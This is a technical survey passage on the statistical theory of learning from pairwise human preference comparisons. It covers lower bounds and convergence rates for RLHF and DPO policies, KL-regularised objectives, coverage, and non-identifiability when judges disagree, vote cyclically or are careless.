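The suboptimality gap of a policy is the expected true score of the best policy minus that of the learned one. When the squared error of the scores falls as 1/n, the gap may fall as 1/√n, as 1/n or exponentially, or it may not fall. This depends on how the policy uses the scores, which responses the judges compared, and how far the best response scores above the others. The noise scale σ is 1 throughout.

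### Picking the response with the higher score

Suppose a policy has to pick one of two responses after n votes, and their score gap is either 1/√n or −1/√n. By the two-point calculation, any rule picks the worse response with probability at least 1/4 for one of the two signs. Each mistake costs 1/√n, the score gap itself and not its square, so

worst-case suboptimality gap ≥ 1/(4√n)

This is 0.025 for 100 votes and 0.0025 for 10,000. Majority vote comes close to it. It does worst when the scores differ by about 1.5/√n. It then picks the worse response 23% of the time and loses 0.34/√n on average.

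### Which responses the data cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend this bound to many prompts and a linear score. Let v be the average feature vector of the best response to each prompt, and W the design matrix of the comparisons. The coverage coefficient is

Λ = √(vᵀW⁻¹v)

It is large when the comparisons provide little information about the features of the best responses. As with a single score gap, n/Λ² acts as the effective number of comparisons on the value of the best policy. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and large enough n, every method has a suboptimality gap of at least a constant times

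Λ√(d/n)

for some problem with coverage coefficient at most Λ.

The proof applies Assouad's lemma to d/3 prompts with three responses each. At every prompt, judges compare two good responses with a poor one but never with each other. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons at each prompt include the first good response, and a hidden sign decides whether its score is Δ above or Δ below that of the second. Flipping one sign affects only the 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that include the first response at that prompt. The signs therefore stay uncertain as long as Δ is of order Λ√(d/n), and the policy loses Δ at each prompt where it gets the sign wrong. Pinsker's inequality gives a constant of about 0.1.

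For 10 prompts (d = 30) and 200,000 comparisons, the lower bound is 0.0025 when Λ = 2 and 0.0125 when Λ = 10. The first response gets 10,000 votes per prompt in the first case and 400 in the second.

This agrees with the d/√n rate that Scheid and colleagues found for well-chosen pairs. In their hard case, the features point in every direction, so Λ is of order √d even for the best design.

### A policy that never improves

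The usual method doesn't always attain the lower bound of order √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four responses in which picking the response with the highest maximum likelihood score fails for every n. The true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
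| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Judges compare A with B in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and these measure the second weight very well. Only the remaining comparison, between B and C, depends on the first weight. If B wins it, which happens with probability 27%, the MLE makes the first weight as large as the cap on the weights allows. A and B then appear to be the best responses, and the policy picks one of them and loses at least 1.

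Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality gap is at least 0.1, and for large n it is about 0.27. The theorem is stated for every n above 1, but the proof assumes n above 500. The squared error in the compared score gaps still goes to zero, because the badly measured pair makes up only 1/n of the comparisons. As with the barbell graph, the problem would hardly show up in held-out votes.

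### Pessimism

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty before choosing. They form a confidence set, which contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, and judge each policy by its lowest value over that set. If u is the average feature vector of the responses that a policy picks, this pessimistic value is

estimated value − f√(uᵀW⁻¹u), where f is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

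In the example, √(uᵀW⁻¹u) is about √n for A and B and about 1 for D. The deduction for A and B therefore doesn't shrink as n grows, while the deduction for D shrinks as 1/√n. The policy picks D if there are enough votes, but with fewer it may pick C and lose only 0.1.

The guarantee needs good coverage only for the best policy. If the true weights are in the confidence set, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The learned policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy. Its true value is therefore at most 2fΛ below that of the best policy. This bound matches the lower bound in its dependence on d, n and Λ, but the constant grows exponentially with the allowed range of scores.

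To adapt the method to comparisons, Zhu and colleagues first subtract a reference vector from all the features, which doesn't change any choice between responses. Votes give no information about a feature that all the options share, so without this step the deduction for it could be enormous. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

They also simulated the four-response example 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500. As the sample size grew, the error in the compared gaps fell and the pessimistic policy's suboptimality gap approached zero, but the plain policy did not improve.

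Pessimism can't make up for missing comparisons if the best response might be one that the data don't cover. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, consider two responses whose feature difference is not a linear combination of the feature differences between compared responses. A second set of weights then gives the same vote probabilities but a different best response. For any method, the suboptimality gaps under the two sets of weights add up to more than a fixed positive amount, however large n is.

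The confidence set is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting model, which also keeps it near the responses that the data cover. The penalty also changes the rate.

### Why a penalty makes the loss quadratic

Let π₀ be the reference policy, usually the language model before preference training, and s(a) the true score of response a. For one prompt, the penalised objective, which Wu and colleagues also use with β in place of η, is

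J(π) = expected score under π − KL(π‖π₀)/η

A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective doesn't always pick the top response. It multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(ηs(a))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for s(a) and substituting it into J gives J(π) = (log Z)/η − KL(π‖π\*)/η. The penalised suboptimality gap of any policy is therefore exactly

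J(π\*) − J(π) = KL(π‖π\*)/η

Now suppose that the estimated scores are s(a) + e(a), and that the developer finds the best policy for them. Call it π̂. It is proportional to π\*(a) exp(ηe(a)), so

KL(π̂‖π\*) = η × (mean of e under π̂) − log(mean of exp(ηe) under π\*)

Let m and V be the mean and variance of e under π\*. To second order in e, the first term is η(m + ηV) and the second is ηm + η²V/2. The difference is η²V/2, and dividing by η gives

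penalised suboptimality gap ≈ ηV/2

The linear terms cancel because π\* maximizes a smooth objective, so small changes to the policy lower the objective only to second order. An error that is the same for every response has no effect. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves, without the approximation, that the gap is at most η times the squared score error, averaged under the best policy for some scores between the estimated and the true ones.

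With two responses, equal reference probabilities and η = 1, π\* picks each response as often as BTL judges would. V is p(1 − p) times the squared error in the score gap. The MLE's variance for that gap is about 1/(np(1 − p)), so the expected penalised gap is about 1/(2n) whatever the score gap. That is 0.005 for 100 votes and 0.00005 for 10,000.

This faster rate describes convergence to π\*, which still gives some probability to worse responses. The expected score of π\* can be lower than the best response's score by up to log(1/p₀)/η, where p₀ is the reference probability of the best response. With p₀ = 1% and η = 10, this limit is 0.46, and more votes don't reduce it.

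### Two regimes in the lower bound

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons. For any target gap ε below 1/256 and any η above 4, there is a problem in which every method needs at least a constant times

min{η log N/ε, log N/ε²}

comparisons to bring the penalised gap down to ε. Here N is the number of score functions needed to approximate every allowed one to within ε. For linear scores, log N is of order d, up to a logarithm.

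The candidates again form a hypercube. There are M prompts with two equally likely reference responses each, and a sign for each prompt decides which response has the higher score. The score gap is always c. If a policy gives the better response a probability of 1/2 or less, its penalised loss at that prompt is at least

log cosh(ηc/2)/η

This is about ηc²/8 when ηc is small and about c/2 when ηc is large. With n/M votes per prompt, the signs stay uncertain if c is of order √(M/n). The lower bound on the penalised gap is then of order ηM/n when ηc is small and √(M/n) when ηc is large.

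The regimes meet where ηc is of order 1, which corresponds to a target of about 1/η and about η²M comparisons. In the proof of a parallel theorem for numerical ratings, the switch is at ε = 1/(64η). For a target of 0.001, the bound is proportional to 10,000 log N if η = 10 and to 1,000,000 log N if η = 10,000. The penalty at η = 10,000 is so weak that the policy behaves almost as if it picked the top response, and its error falls at the slower rate until n is very large.

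### Reward models compared with direct preference optimisation

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the votes without a separate reward model. They assume a linear score with d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Apart from coverage and the cost of the penalty itself, their bounds are of order

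√(d_R/n) for RLHF and ηd_P/n for DPO

They conclude that RLHF does better when there are few comparisons or when the score needs far fewer parameters than the policy, and that DPO does better when n is large and η is fixed. To approach the best unpenalised policy, however, DPO has to weaken the penalty as n grows. The best choice, 1/η = √(d_P/n), gives DPO a rate of √(d_P/n), which differs from RLHF's rate only in the dimension. With 100 score features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the rates are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants.

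The conclusion about dimensions is more convincing than the one about large n. Under the quadratic bound, the penalised gap of RLHF also falls as 1/n for fixed η and good coverage. Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if RLHF and DPO both optimise exactly over the same class of scores, DPO is just a rewriting of RLHF. They then learn the same policy, so neither can have a better rate, and the apparent advantage of DPO comes from a looser analysis of RLHF.

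### Fresh comparisons from the improved policy

The quadratic loss weights score errors by how often the final policy gives each response. Comparisons of the reference policy's responses may be concentrated elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore collect data in two stages:

1. Judges compare pairs of responses from the reference policy. This stage needs of order η²D² log N comparisons, where D is a coverage coefficient for the reference policy, and it brings every score error below about 1/η.
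2. The developer trains an intermediate policy on those scores, and judges compare pairs of its responses. This stage needs of order η log N/ε comparisons.

After the first stage, the intermediate policy gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under the final policy. The second stage then estimates the scores where errors matter. Poor coverage increases only the number of comparisons needed in the first stage, and that number hardly grows as ε shrinks. In earlier guarantees, a coverage coefficient multiplied the total number of comparisons.

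For example, suppose the reference policy gives two excellent, equally good responses a probability of 1% each, and gives the remaining 98% to a mediocre response whose score is lower by 2. With η = 5, the best penalised policy gives the mediocre response only 0.2%. About 200 in a million pairs drawn from the reference policy compare the two excellent responses directly, whereas about half of the pairs drawn from the best penalised policy do.

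For large n, the Fisher information of each set of pairs gives the MLE a penalised gap of about 579/n with reference pairs and 17/n with fresh ones. No method restricted to reference pairs can do much better than 579/n near these scores when n is large, because the limit on large-sample accuracy applies to every estimator. About 23,000 reference comparisons would reduce the error in the score difference between the excellent responses to 0.2, or 1/η. After that, each fresh comparison is worth about 34 reference comparisons. Both penalised gaps fall as 1/n, so fresh data improve the constant but not the rate.

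Zhao and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations with five possible responses and ten-dimensional prompts. With the same number of comparisons, two-stage sampling had a much smaller penalised gap than sampling from the reference policy alone. Their theorem assumes that the BTL model holds, that the class of scores contains the true one, and that the developer can find the best policy for any scores exactly. The required numbers of comparisons grow exponentially with the range of the scores.

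### When the best response has a clear lead

In the worst case for picking a response, the score gap shrinks as the number of votes grows. For a fixed gap g between two responses, majority vote picks the worse one with probability at most

1/cosh(g/2)ⁿ ≈ exp(−ng²/8)

where the approximation holds for small g. For a gap of 0.5, about 450 votes bring this bound down to one in a million.

Chen and Tan prove the corresponding result for linear scores. To estimate the score gap between two responses, their method writes the feature difference q as a combination of the compared differences, choosing the weights that minimise a bound on the variance. The smallest value of this bound is proportional to qᵀW⁻¹q, the quantity that determines the effective number of comparisons. The difficulty of the whole problem is

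H = largest value of qᵀW⁻¹q/(score gap)²

over all pairs of a best response and a worse response to the same prompt. For large enough n, the expected suboptimality gap is at most exp(−n/(CH)), with a constant C that depends on the range of scores. Halving the smallest lead can therefore quadruple the comparisons needed.

They also prove a lower bound with an exponent of the same order for problems in which one response is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. Each such problem has a companion with different weights and an H at most eight times as large. No method can make the suboptimality gap fall faster than exp(−n/(C′H)) on both, where C′ is another constant. The same method also has a worst-case guarantee of order 1/√n at every n.

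(With privacy for single votes, Chen and Tan find an exponent of the same order for large n, while Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect whole records and find an extra term in the penalised gap.)

Kang studies the usual penalised training but evaluates only the response that the learned scores rank highest. If the best response leads by a fixed margin, the expected loss of the top-ranked response falls exponentially in n, while the known bound on the penalised gap falls only as 1/n. When the developer retrains after every new comparison, the total loss of the top-ranked responses stays bounded over any number of rounds. The bound on the total penalised gap grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, because it sums a gap of order 1/t for each round t.

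The proof uses the margin to show that any score function ranking a wrong response first on a noticeable share of prompts has an expected log-loss higher than the true function's by at least a fixed amount. The MLE can choose such a function only if its log-loss on the sample is no higher than the true function's, and the probability of this falls exponentially as the sample grows.

Kang's margin condition is demanding because it applies to every score function the learner might fit, not just the true one. If the weights of a linear score can vary continuously, then between weights that favour one response and weights that favour another, there are weights that produce a tie for the best response. Such a class therefore satisfies the condition only if the best response is the same for all allowed weights, which leaves nothing to learn about which response is best. Chen and Tan need a margin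 only under the true weights, but the n at which their bound takes effect depends on those unknown weights. Near-ties for the best response are likely for a language model, because it can phrase the same good answer in many ways.

### The rates side by side

The table gives the general rates up to constants and logarithms. It also gives the values for a single pair of responses, using the MLE or majority vote.

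| What is measured | Conditions | General rate | One pair, 100 votes | One pair, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the compared score gaps | Capped scores; evenly matched pair | d/n | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Loss from the response picked | Worst scores for each n; coverage Λ | Λ√(d/n) | 0.034 | 0.0034 |
| Penalised suboptimality gap | Fixed η (1 for the pair); good coverage; n above η²d | ηd/n | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
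| Loss from the response picked | Fixed lead (1 for the pair) | exp(−n/H) | Below 0.00001 | Practically zero |

Of the two rows for the response picked, the minimax bound fixes n and then takes the hardest score gap for that n, which is of order 1/√n, while the exponential bound fixes the gap and then lets n grow. At a gap of 1/√n, the exponential bound on the probability of a mistake is exp(−1/8), about 0.88, for every n, so it doesn't contradict the minimax bound.

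The penalised gap falls more slowly than the loss under a fixed lead because it depends on all the probabilities in the policy. A hundred votes are enough to show which of two responses is better if their scores differ by 1, but they leave a standard error of 0.23 in that difference, and the penalised policy depends on the size of the difference.

Score gaps usually vary across prompts, so neither the worst case nor a fixed lead is typical. Suppose each prompt has two responses and n votes, and the gaps between the responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Majority vote makes most of its mistakes on prompts where the gap is below about 1/√n. These prompts are a fraction of order 1/√n of the total, and each mistake on them loses at most about 1/√n, so the average loss per prompt is of order 1/n. For large n, the exact calculation gives 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 votes per prompt, which is less than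 a third of the worst case.

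## Which errors remain however many comparisons are collected?

The lower bounds on squared error fell as n grew because enough votes can separate any two score functions that predict different votes. If two score functions produce exactly the same distribution of votes, their total variation distance is zero for every n, and the two-point method gives a floor that never falls. Suppose the quantity to estimate equals a under one of them and b under the other. Then, for any number of comparisons,

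worst-case squared error ≥ (a − b)²/4

Always answering (a + b)/2 attains this bound at these two candidates, so the votes do not help distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data cannot determine it. The constant we can add to every score is also non-identifiable, but this is harmless because the constant affects no choice.

Theorems with a 1/n rate exclude the cases where error remains by assuming that all judges share one true score, that their votes follow a known model, and that the compared pairs depend on every weight. Careless judges violate the second assumption. With a score gap of 3 (σ = 1), the better option wins 95.3% of votes. If judges press a random button 10% of the time, it wins 90.7%, the same share it would win with attentive judges and a gap of 2.28. A learner who doesn't know how careless the judges are therefore has a worst-case squared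 error of at least 0.13 on that pair, however many votes are collected. Comparisons with a third option can reveal the carelessness, because the three score gaps must be consistent with each other.

### Two groups whose votes cancel

Disagreement between users is harder to deal with. Suppose a fifth of users strongly prefer response A, the rest mildly prefer B, and each user votes once.

| Group | Share of users | Score gap, A minus B | Votes for A |
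|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for A | 20% | 6 | 99.8% |
| Mild preference for B | 80% | −0.51 | 37.6% |
| All users | 100% | 0.79 on average | 50% |

The average gap is 0.79 in favor of A, yet the votes split evenly. A very strong preference can't add more than one vote, because the logistic curve is flat at large gaps. If we swap A and B in the table, the average gap becomes −0.79 and the votes still split evenly. Every estimator of the average gap therefore has a squared error of at least 0.63 in one of these two populations, for every n.

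The maximum likelihood estimator converges to a gap of zero. After n votes, its squared error is about 0.63 + 4/n, which is 0.67 for 100 votes and 0.63 for 10,000. Its standard error keeps shrinking, so a developer who looked only at the standard error would think the estimate was becoming accurate.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves in general that anonymous votes don't determine the average score. It also proves that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator (one that minimises a sum with one term per observation) can consistently estimate how much the score gap varies between users. Both results, like the table, assume that we can compare the strength of one person's preference with another's, because without that assumption there is no average score to estimate.

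### What an even split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the BTL model and ask what can be learned from a split vote about its cause. For each person, take the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. Let μ and τ be the mean and variance of this difference across people. Let α be the share of responses that would be "neither" if the form allowed it. They assume that people with no preference pick at random when they have to choose.

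One anonymous vote per person determines μ and nothing else. Any α and τ fit the votes as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If A wins 70% of votes, μ is 0.4, α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ can be as high as 0.84. An even split fits three very different populations:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
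| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A developer might want to average out the disagreement in the first population, train personalised models in the second and ask a clearer question in the third. Any test that uses only the votes to distinguish two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

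Asking some people the same question twice identifies τ, since the last two columns of the table always differ by τ/2. Offering "neither" as an answer identifies α. When τ and α lie at least 0.13 from the decision thresholds, the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 36,000 ordinary votes, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the "neither" option to choose the right one of the three responses for a single question with 95% confidence. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes per question and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough to choose reliably.

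But repeating a question once doesn't recover the average score gap. In the 20–80 example, τ is 0.25 whether the strong minority prefers A or B, and the pairs of answers have the same distribution in both populations. Asking a third time would distinguish the populations. If the minority prefers A, 24.1% of people choose A all three times and 19.5% choose B all three times. These percentages assume that people answer independently each time, which is doubtful if they remember the question.

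### The cost to the average user

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this ambiguity costs a policy. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and votes according to a BTL model whose score is β times the utility. A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case and as n goes to infinity. They prove that if each user gives one comparison and there are many options, every method has a distortion of at least

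(β/2)/tanh(β/2)

The construction resembles the 20–80 example. With β = 5, let 19.9% of users have utility 1 for a special option and 0 for the others, while the rest have utility 0 for the special option and 0.1 for each of the others. The special option's average utility is then 0.199, about 2.5 times the others' 0.080. But every vote is a fair coin toss whichever option is special, so no method can guarantee picking the special option from 100 with probability above 1%.

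| β | Largest chance that a user picks the better option | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The unavoidable loss is small if nobody feels strongly, because the logistic curve is then almost straight and votes nearly add up like utilities.

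Nash learning from human feedback attains the lower bound exactly. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of the pooled votes against every other allowed policy. The win rate of a policy with average utility U against one with average utility V exceeds 1/2 by at most β(U/4 − ℓV), where ℓ = tanh(β/2)/(2β). Let U be the average utility of the learned policy and V that of the best policy. The learned policy wins at least half the votes against the best one, so U/4 is at least ℓV. Therefore V/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the lower bound.

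RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which judges compare options a and b almost entirely with a popular option c, which the reference policy almost never produces. The majority prefers a to b, but a tiny minority that loves b gives it a few more wins against c than a gets. The fitted score is therefore higher for b, and the policy moves to b. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially in β.

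Distortion depends on where zero utility lies. If we add 1 to all utilities in the example with β = 5, no vote changes, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1. The absolute loss stays at 0.12. The lower bound holds for all methods only if each user makes one comparison. If users make two or more, it covers only methods that give little probability to an option that loses to every other option, so it might not hold for a method that tracks which votes come from the same user.

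### Hidden types and a third option

When the score is linear in the features, users may belong to hidden types that weigh those features differently. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the users have weights θ and half have −θ. The votes on every pair split evenly, just as they would if all users were indifferent, so the types can't be identified even from infinitely many users if each casts only one binary vote.

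Choices among three options can distinguish users who disagree from users who are indifferent, even when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose the options differ in one feature, with values 1, 0 and −1, and half the users give it weight 2 while the other half give it weight −2. The middle option is nobody's favourite and gets 12% of the choices, while each of the others gets 44%. Indifferent users would choose each option a third of the time. A third option improves only the constant in the error when everyone shares one score, but when users' scores differ in this way, it determines whether any estimator can succeed.

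Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, proved by Jeremy Fox and colleagues in 2012, under which one choice among three or more options per user identifies the whole distribution of weights. It has these conditions:

- Each user has a linear score and chooses according to the BTL model extended to several options.
- The options' features vary in every direction around zero.
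- A user's weights are independent of the options that the user sees.
- The moments of the distribution of weights don't grow too quickly.

The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't tell a developer how many users to ask.

In a simulation, each user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice between phrases. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best policy for each personality. The inferred types come from a method that alternates between guessing each user's type and training a policy for each type.

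| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Inferred types, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Inferred types, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The third option improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what is possible when the types are known. Part of the gain may have come from the extra information that a choice among three options provides over a choice between two.

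Many varied comparisons per user would identify each user's weights separately. This requires at least as many comparisons per user as there are features, which is 4,096 for a typical reward-model head.

If we need only the users' average weights, binary votes can be enough under a linear score. When two options have very similar features, every user's score gap is small. The logistic curve is nearly straight over such small gaps, so the pooled votes depend on the average gap. In the 20–80 example, suppose we can construct two responses that differ in the same way as A and B but by a tenth as much. The one resembling A then wins 51.9% of votes, which gives an estimated average gap of 0.76 between A and B, close to the true 0.79. This method needs about 100 times as many votes for the same standard error, and it assumes that the linear score holds for every user.

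### Perfect rankings without magnitudes

Votes may not show how strong preferences are, even if all judges agree and never make mistakes. Suppose a language model can answer either directly or carefully, but can't tell which queries need care. Judges prefer the direct answer on 60 of 100 queries and the careful one on 40. If careful answers raise utility by 1 where they are preferred and lower it by 0.1 elsewhere, always answering carefully is better by 0.34 per query on average. If direct answers raise utility by 1 where they are preferred and lower it by 0.1 elsewhere, always answering directly is better by 0.56. The judges' rankings are the same in both cases, so any rule that learns only from these comparisons loses at least 0.21 per query on average in one of them.

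Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a general version in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They model post-training as learning which of |S| existing strategies to use for each query. For every pretrained model and every training algorithm, there is a utility function for which the best reachable model's average utility is at least of order √|S| times the trained model's. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited, noiseless rankings during training. The result assumes that queries far outnumber both the strategies and the categories of query that the model can distinguish.

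Noise in the votes could in principle provide the missing magnitudes, depending on how the model defines utility. If utility is the BTL score, repeated votes on one query identify the utilities up to a harmless additive constant, and Zhao, Dai and Awasthi accept that their impossibility doesn't apply. But if utility is the BTL strength, whose logarithm is the score, votes identify the utilities on each query only up to a multiplicative factor. A learner then can't tell whether a query matters a little or a lot, and the unavoidable ratio is of order |S|. Both definitions give the same vote probabilities, so collecting more votes can't show which one is right.

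They also tested whether judges penalise careful reasoning. For each of 50 questions, they gave Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers, one of which backtracked, and asked it to choose. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the judge was a language model, not a person, and the more direct of two correct answers may be better.

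Ratings can supply the magnitudes. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting rule that keeps the distortion below a constant with only on the order of log²|S| ratings (about 48 for 1,000 strategies, ignoring constant factors). When the model is correct and there is one true score, ratings and comparisons have the same 1/n rate, so ratings have this advantage only when comparisons fail to identify the target. The advantage also requires people to use the rating scale consistently across queries.

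### Disagreements that form a cycle

Sometimes no single score can reproduce the pooled votes. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08, but score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best single score treats all three responses as equal, which leaves an excess log-loss of 0.057 nats per comparison, however many comparisons are collected.

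*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how a reward model's features affect this problem. It splits the excess log-loss exactly into an embedding loss, which comes from features that make different responses look the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from votes that no score on those features can fit. In the paper's version of the example, A and C have the same value for one feature but differ in another.

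| Features in the reward model | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared feature | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With only the shared feature, A and C look the same. One beats B and the other loses to it, so the votes appear evenly split and the cycle can't be seen. Adding the other feature makes the cycle visible again.

Dong and colleagues prove that the total of the embedding loss and the agreement cost is at least twice the mean squared error that merging responses causes in vote probabilities, plus a term that grows with the probability that three random responses form a cycle. They measured both parts on synthetic votes, joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench), using two pretrained text encoders for the real data. The embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as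 the number of feature dimensions grew, both for reward models and for DPO. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

If each set of features contains the previous one, a learner can ignore the new features, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. A rising total, as in that last finding, must then come from how the scores were fitted. The agreement cost limits any single score, but it isn't a reason to expect the best possible fit to get worse with richer features. With limited data, the d/n estimation error is a better reason to use fewer features.

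### Rare clues and narrow channels

Two other lower bounds start from imperfect feedback, and only one of them stays fixed as n grows.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, compares two possible worlds whose rewards differ on a fraction α of prompts. On those prompts, votes lean towards one answer or the other by ε, depending on the world, and elsewhere they are coin tosses. If choosing the policy for the wrong world costs γ, the worst-case suboptimality gap after n queries is at least

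(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε²

This is the Bretagnolle-Huber argument with nα informative votes. Rare and weak clues slow learning but don't create a permanent error. For α = 1% and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.034γ after 10,000 queries and less than a billionth of γ after 100,000.

If the feedback worked as the paper describes it in words, some error would remain however many comparisons were collected. Under that description, votes favour the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. The better answer also changes between the worlds, so the two reversals cancel and the votes have the same distribution in both. With two mirrored answers, every method then loses at least γ/2 in one of the worlds, whatever the number of comparisons n. The proof uses votes whose distribution differs between the worlds, so the published bound applies only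 to such votes.

Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags the informative prompts. To bring the gap down to 1% of γ in the same example, a majority vote needs about 920 labels on flagged prompts. Finding those flagged prompts takes about 92,000 prompts in total, so the oracle reduces the labelling work but not the number of prompts needed.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a communication channel that can transmit at most C nats of information about what they want. Suppose the target is one of M equally likely possibilities, and acting on the wrong one costs at least L. By Fano's inequality, the expected loss is at least

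L × [1 − (C + log 2)/log M]

The size of the training set doesn't appear in the lower bound. With M = 1,000, L = 1 and a single binary vote, C is at most log 2 and the lower bound is 0.80.

This lower bound stays the same however many examples are collected, because each example has a new target and the learner sees only one answer about it. Millions of answers about other targets can teach the learner how people express themselves, but not what this person wants. If n people answer independently about the same target, the information can grow to nC, and in this example the bound reaches zero after nine binary votes. Cao's result therefore applies to an assistant that has to serve a new user after one piece of feedback, but not to estimating one fixed set of scores from many comparisons.

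### More modest targets

A developer can also aim for something the votes do identify, such as the pooled probability that A beats B, which the vote share estimates at the usual 1/n rate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting a BTL model when the model is wrong finds the BTL probabilities closest to the pooled ones in KL divergence. The fitted scores still summarize how people vote, but they may not be any one person's scores or the average scores.

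In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) estimate which option has the higher average utility, but not by how much. They replace the log-loss with a classification loss, which measures whether the score predicts the winner. Under what they call mild assumptions, the estimated order becomes correct as n grows. Those assumptions must exclude the 20–80 example, where no method can learn the order from votes on that pair. In simulations with a panel of artificial personas, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8% under their method.

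Another possibility is to replace the single score with several. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses k scores and predicts that the share of users who prefer A to B equals the share of the k scores that rank A higher. Some set of k scores predicts these shares with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k), so with 25 scores the typical error can be kept to at most 10 percentage points. Such a set can even reproduce a cycle. The proof draws k annotators at random and uses each one's score, so it establishes that a good set exists but doesn't provide a way to find one from a single vote per person.
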